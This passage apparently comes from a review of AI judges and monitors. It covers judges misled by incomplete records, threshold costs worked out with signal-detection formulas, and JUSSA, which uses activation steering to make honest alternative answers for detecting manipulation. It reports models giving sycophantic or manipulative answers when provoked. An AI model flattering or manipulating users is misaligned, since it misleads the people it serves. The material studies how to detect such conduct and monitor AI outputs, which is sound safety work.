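| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The table covers only the outdated citations whose replacement was missing from the record. The judges had enough information to catch most of them, but relied on the record instead. Wording the line accurately, as "no replacement recorded", didn't help.

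When the judges were warned that the record was incomplete, or shown it as an unverified note, all except Gemma again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching. But the judges also went back to rejecting correct answers that cited a standard that had been updated but not replaced by a newer one. Hits and false alarms rose together, as they do when a threshold moves. An accurate label can improve discrimination, but a caveat about an unreliable label seems mainly to change how readily the judge objects.

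Shah and colleagues could see this because they counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason, and they included correct answers that resembled the faulty ones. They made some of the answers correct by changing only the date in the question. A judge that distrusted every old document would fail those cases, and one open model did in a pilot.

### What each error costs

Whether a stricter judge is worse depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Chen and colleagues work this out for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. Without a trace, the pooled judges miss about 7 flawed recommendations and reject 195 correct ones. With a detailed trace, they miss none and reject 300 correct ones. If both kinds of error count equally, the total rises from 202 to 300. The detailed trace prevents about 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least 15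 times as harmful as a false alarm.

That ratio is uncertain because it depends on the same four misses. With a 95% margin of error on the miss rate alone, it could be from about 6 to 55. It also depends on how common flawed work is. If only 10% of the recommendations were flawed, the trace would prevent 1.4 misses but add 189 false alarms, so a miss would have to be 135 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify using the trace.

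The same reasoning gives the best threshold for any judge. When the evidence curves are normal and equally wide, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of correct answers × cost of a false alarm) / (share of flawed answers × cost of a miss)]

For a judge with a d′ of 2, this gives:

| Flawed answers | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Flawed rejected | Correct rejected |
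|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 15 | −1.35 | 99% | 64% |
| 10% | 1 | +1.10 | 46% | 2% |
| 10% | 15 | −0.26 | 90% | 23% |

A judge that rejects 64% of correct answers may therefore have the right threshold, if half of the answers are flawed and misses do a lot of harm. The same threshold would be far too strict if only 10% were flawed. The best threshold also depends on d′, so a fix that improves discrimination moves it closer to zero, and a developer should set the threshold again after any fix.

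*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) scores judges that review an AI agent's plans by Youden's J (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate), which weighs both errors equally. For qwen3-next-80b, J falls from 0.42 to 0.04 when the judge is shown the longest trace, and rises back to 0.35 with labels. J doesn't need a correction for extreme rates, so the ceiling doesn't distort it. The drop shows how much less useful the judge became at its actual threshold, but not whether a different threshold would have fixed this.

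Chen and colleagues recommend measuring the false-alarm rate on work known to be correct, and removing or shortening the trace for judges that react to it. Removing the trace does almost no harm in their tasks, where the evidence is visible and the errors are plain. Where errors are subtle, a truthful trace may contain information that the judge needs.

### An honest answer for comparison

A judge that reads one answer by itself may not notice flattery or manipulation. Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, give the judge an alternative answer for comparison. Their method, JUSSA (Judge Using Safety-Steered Alternatives), produces the alternative by applying activation steering to the model that wrote the original answer, and leaves the judge unchanged.

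The steering vector comes from a single example. The researchers take a prompt that provokes a dishonest answer, and an honest answer that the model gave to a neutral version of the same prompt. They then adjust the vector until the model is likely to produce the honest answer even after the provoking prompt:

loss = −Σ log P(next token of the honest answer | provoking prompt, earlier tokens, vector)

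After the model answers a prompt, it answers the same prompt again with the vector added to its activations. The judge sees both answers and scores each for dishonesty from 1 to 10, but only the original answer's score counts.

Comparison can improve discrimination because it removes whatever makes both answers look suspicious. Suppose that dishonesty adds D to the evidence, that the question itself adds noise with variance s², and that each answer adds its own noise with variance e². Then

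d′ for one answer = D / √(s² + e²)

d′ for the comparison = ρD / √(2e²)

where ρ is the share of the dishonesty that steering removes from the alternative. With D = 1, s² = 0.75 and e² = 0.25, d′ is 1 for a single answer and 1.41 for a comparison with a fully honest alternative. If steering removes only half of the dishonesty, d′ falls to 0.71, and the judge would have done better without the comparison.

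In the first test, the small model Gemma 2 2B commented on 300 poems under two prompts. One asked it to be objective, and the other tried to provoke sycophancy by mentioning that the user really liked the poem. GPT-4.1 nano then scored the comments for sycophancy. The last row shows the result when GPT-4.1 nano compared the objective and the provoked comment directly, which isn't possible in normal use.

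| What the judge sees | Average, objective comment | Average, provoked comment | Provoked scored higher | Equal | Provoked scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comment | 1.57 | 2.46 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
| Comment and steered alternative | 3.53 | 6.00 | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
| Both original comments | 3.22 | 4.65 | 88.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

Counting ties as half correct, the judge ranked the two comments on the same poem correctly 71% of the time without the alternative and 87% with it. Adding the same amount to every score couldn't have caused this improvement, so the judge's scores became more informative.

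But part of the improvement may come from scores moving off the bottom of the scale. An average of 1.57 means that, if the scores were whole numbers, at least 43% of the objective comments got the lowest score. A judge that gives many comments a 1 can't show small differences between them, and anything that raises its scores could break those ties. Comparing JUSSA with an ordinary second answer, or with a prompt that asks for higher scores, would show how much the honest alternative contributes.

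The second test used 520 questions in 13 categories of manipulation, such as invented time pressure or omitted facts. GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku both gave higher manipulation scores when shown the alternative, and the increase was larger for provoked answers than for ordinary ones. The single training example came from the false credentials category, but detection improved in the other categories too.

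Eshuijs and colleagues don't report how many honest answers a user would wrongly flag at a given cutoff. The average score for objective comments rose from 1.57 to 3.53, so a user who kept flagging everything above 3 would probably wrongly flag many more of them. A higher cutoff could prevent this, but choosing it requires labelled honest answers. The rankings above compare two comments on the same poem, so they don't show how well a single cutoff would work across all poems.

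The labels are also uncertain, because each answer is labelled honest or manipulative according to the prompt that produced it, and the researchers found that some ordinary answers were manipulative too. For false credentials, GPT-4.1 nano scored the provoked answer as more manipulative in only 52.5% of cases, even when it compared both answers directly. Some accusations counted as false in that category would therefore be correct.
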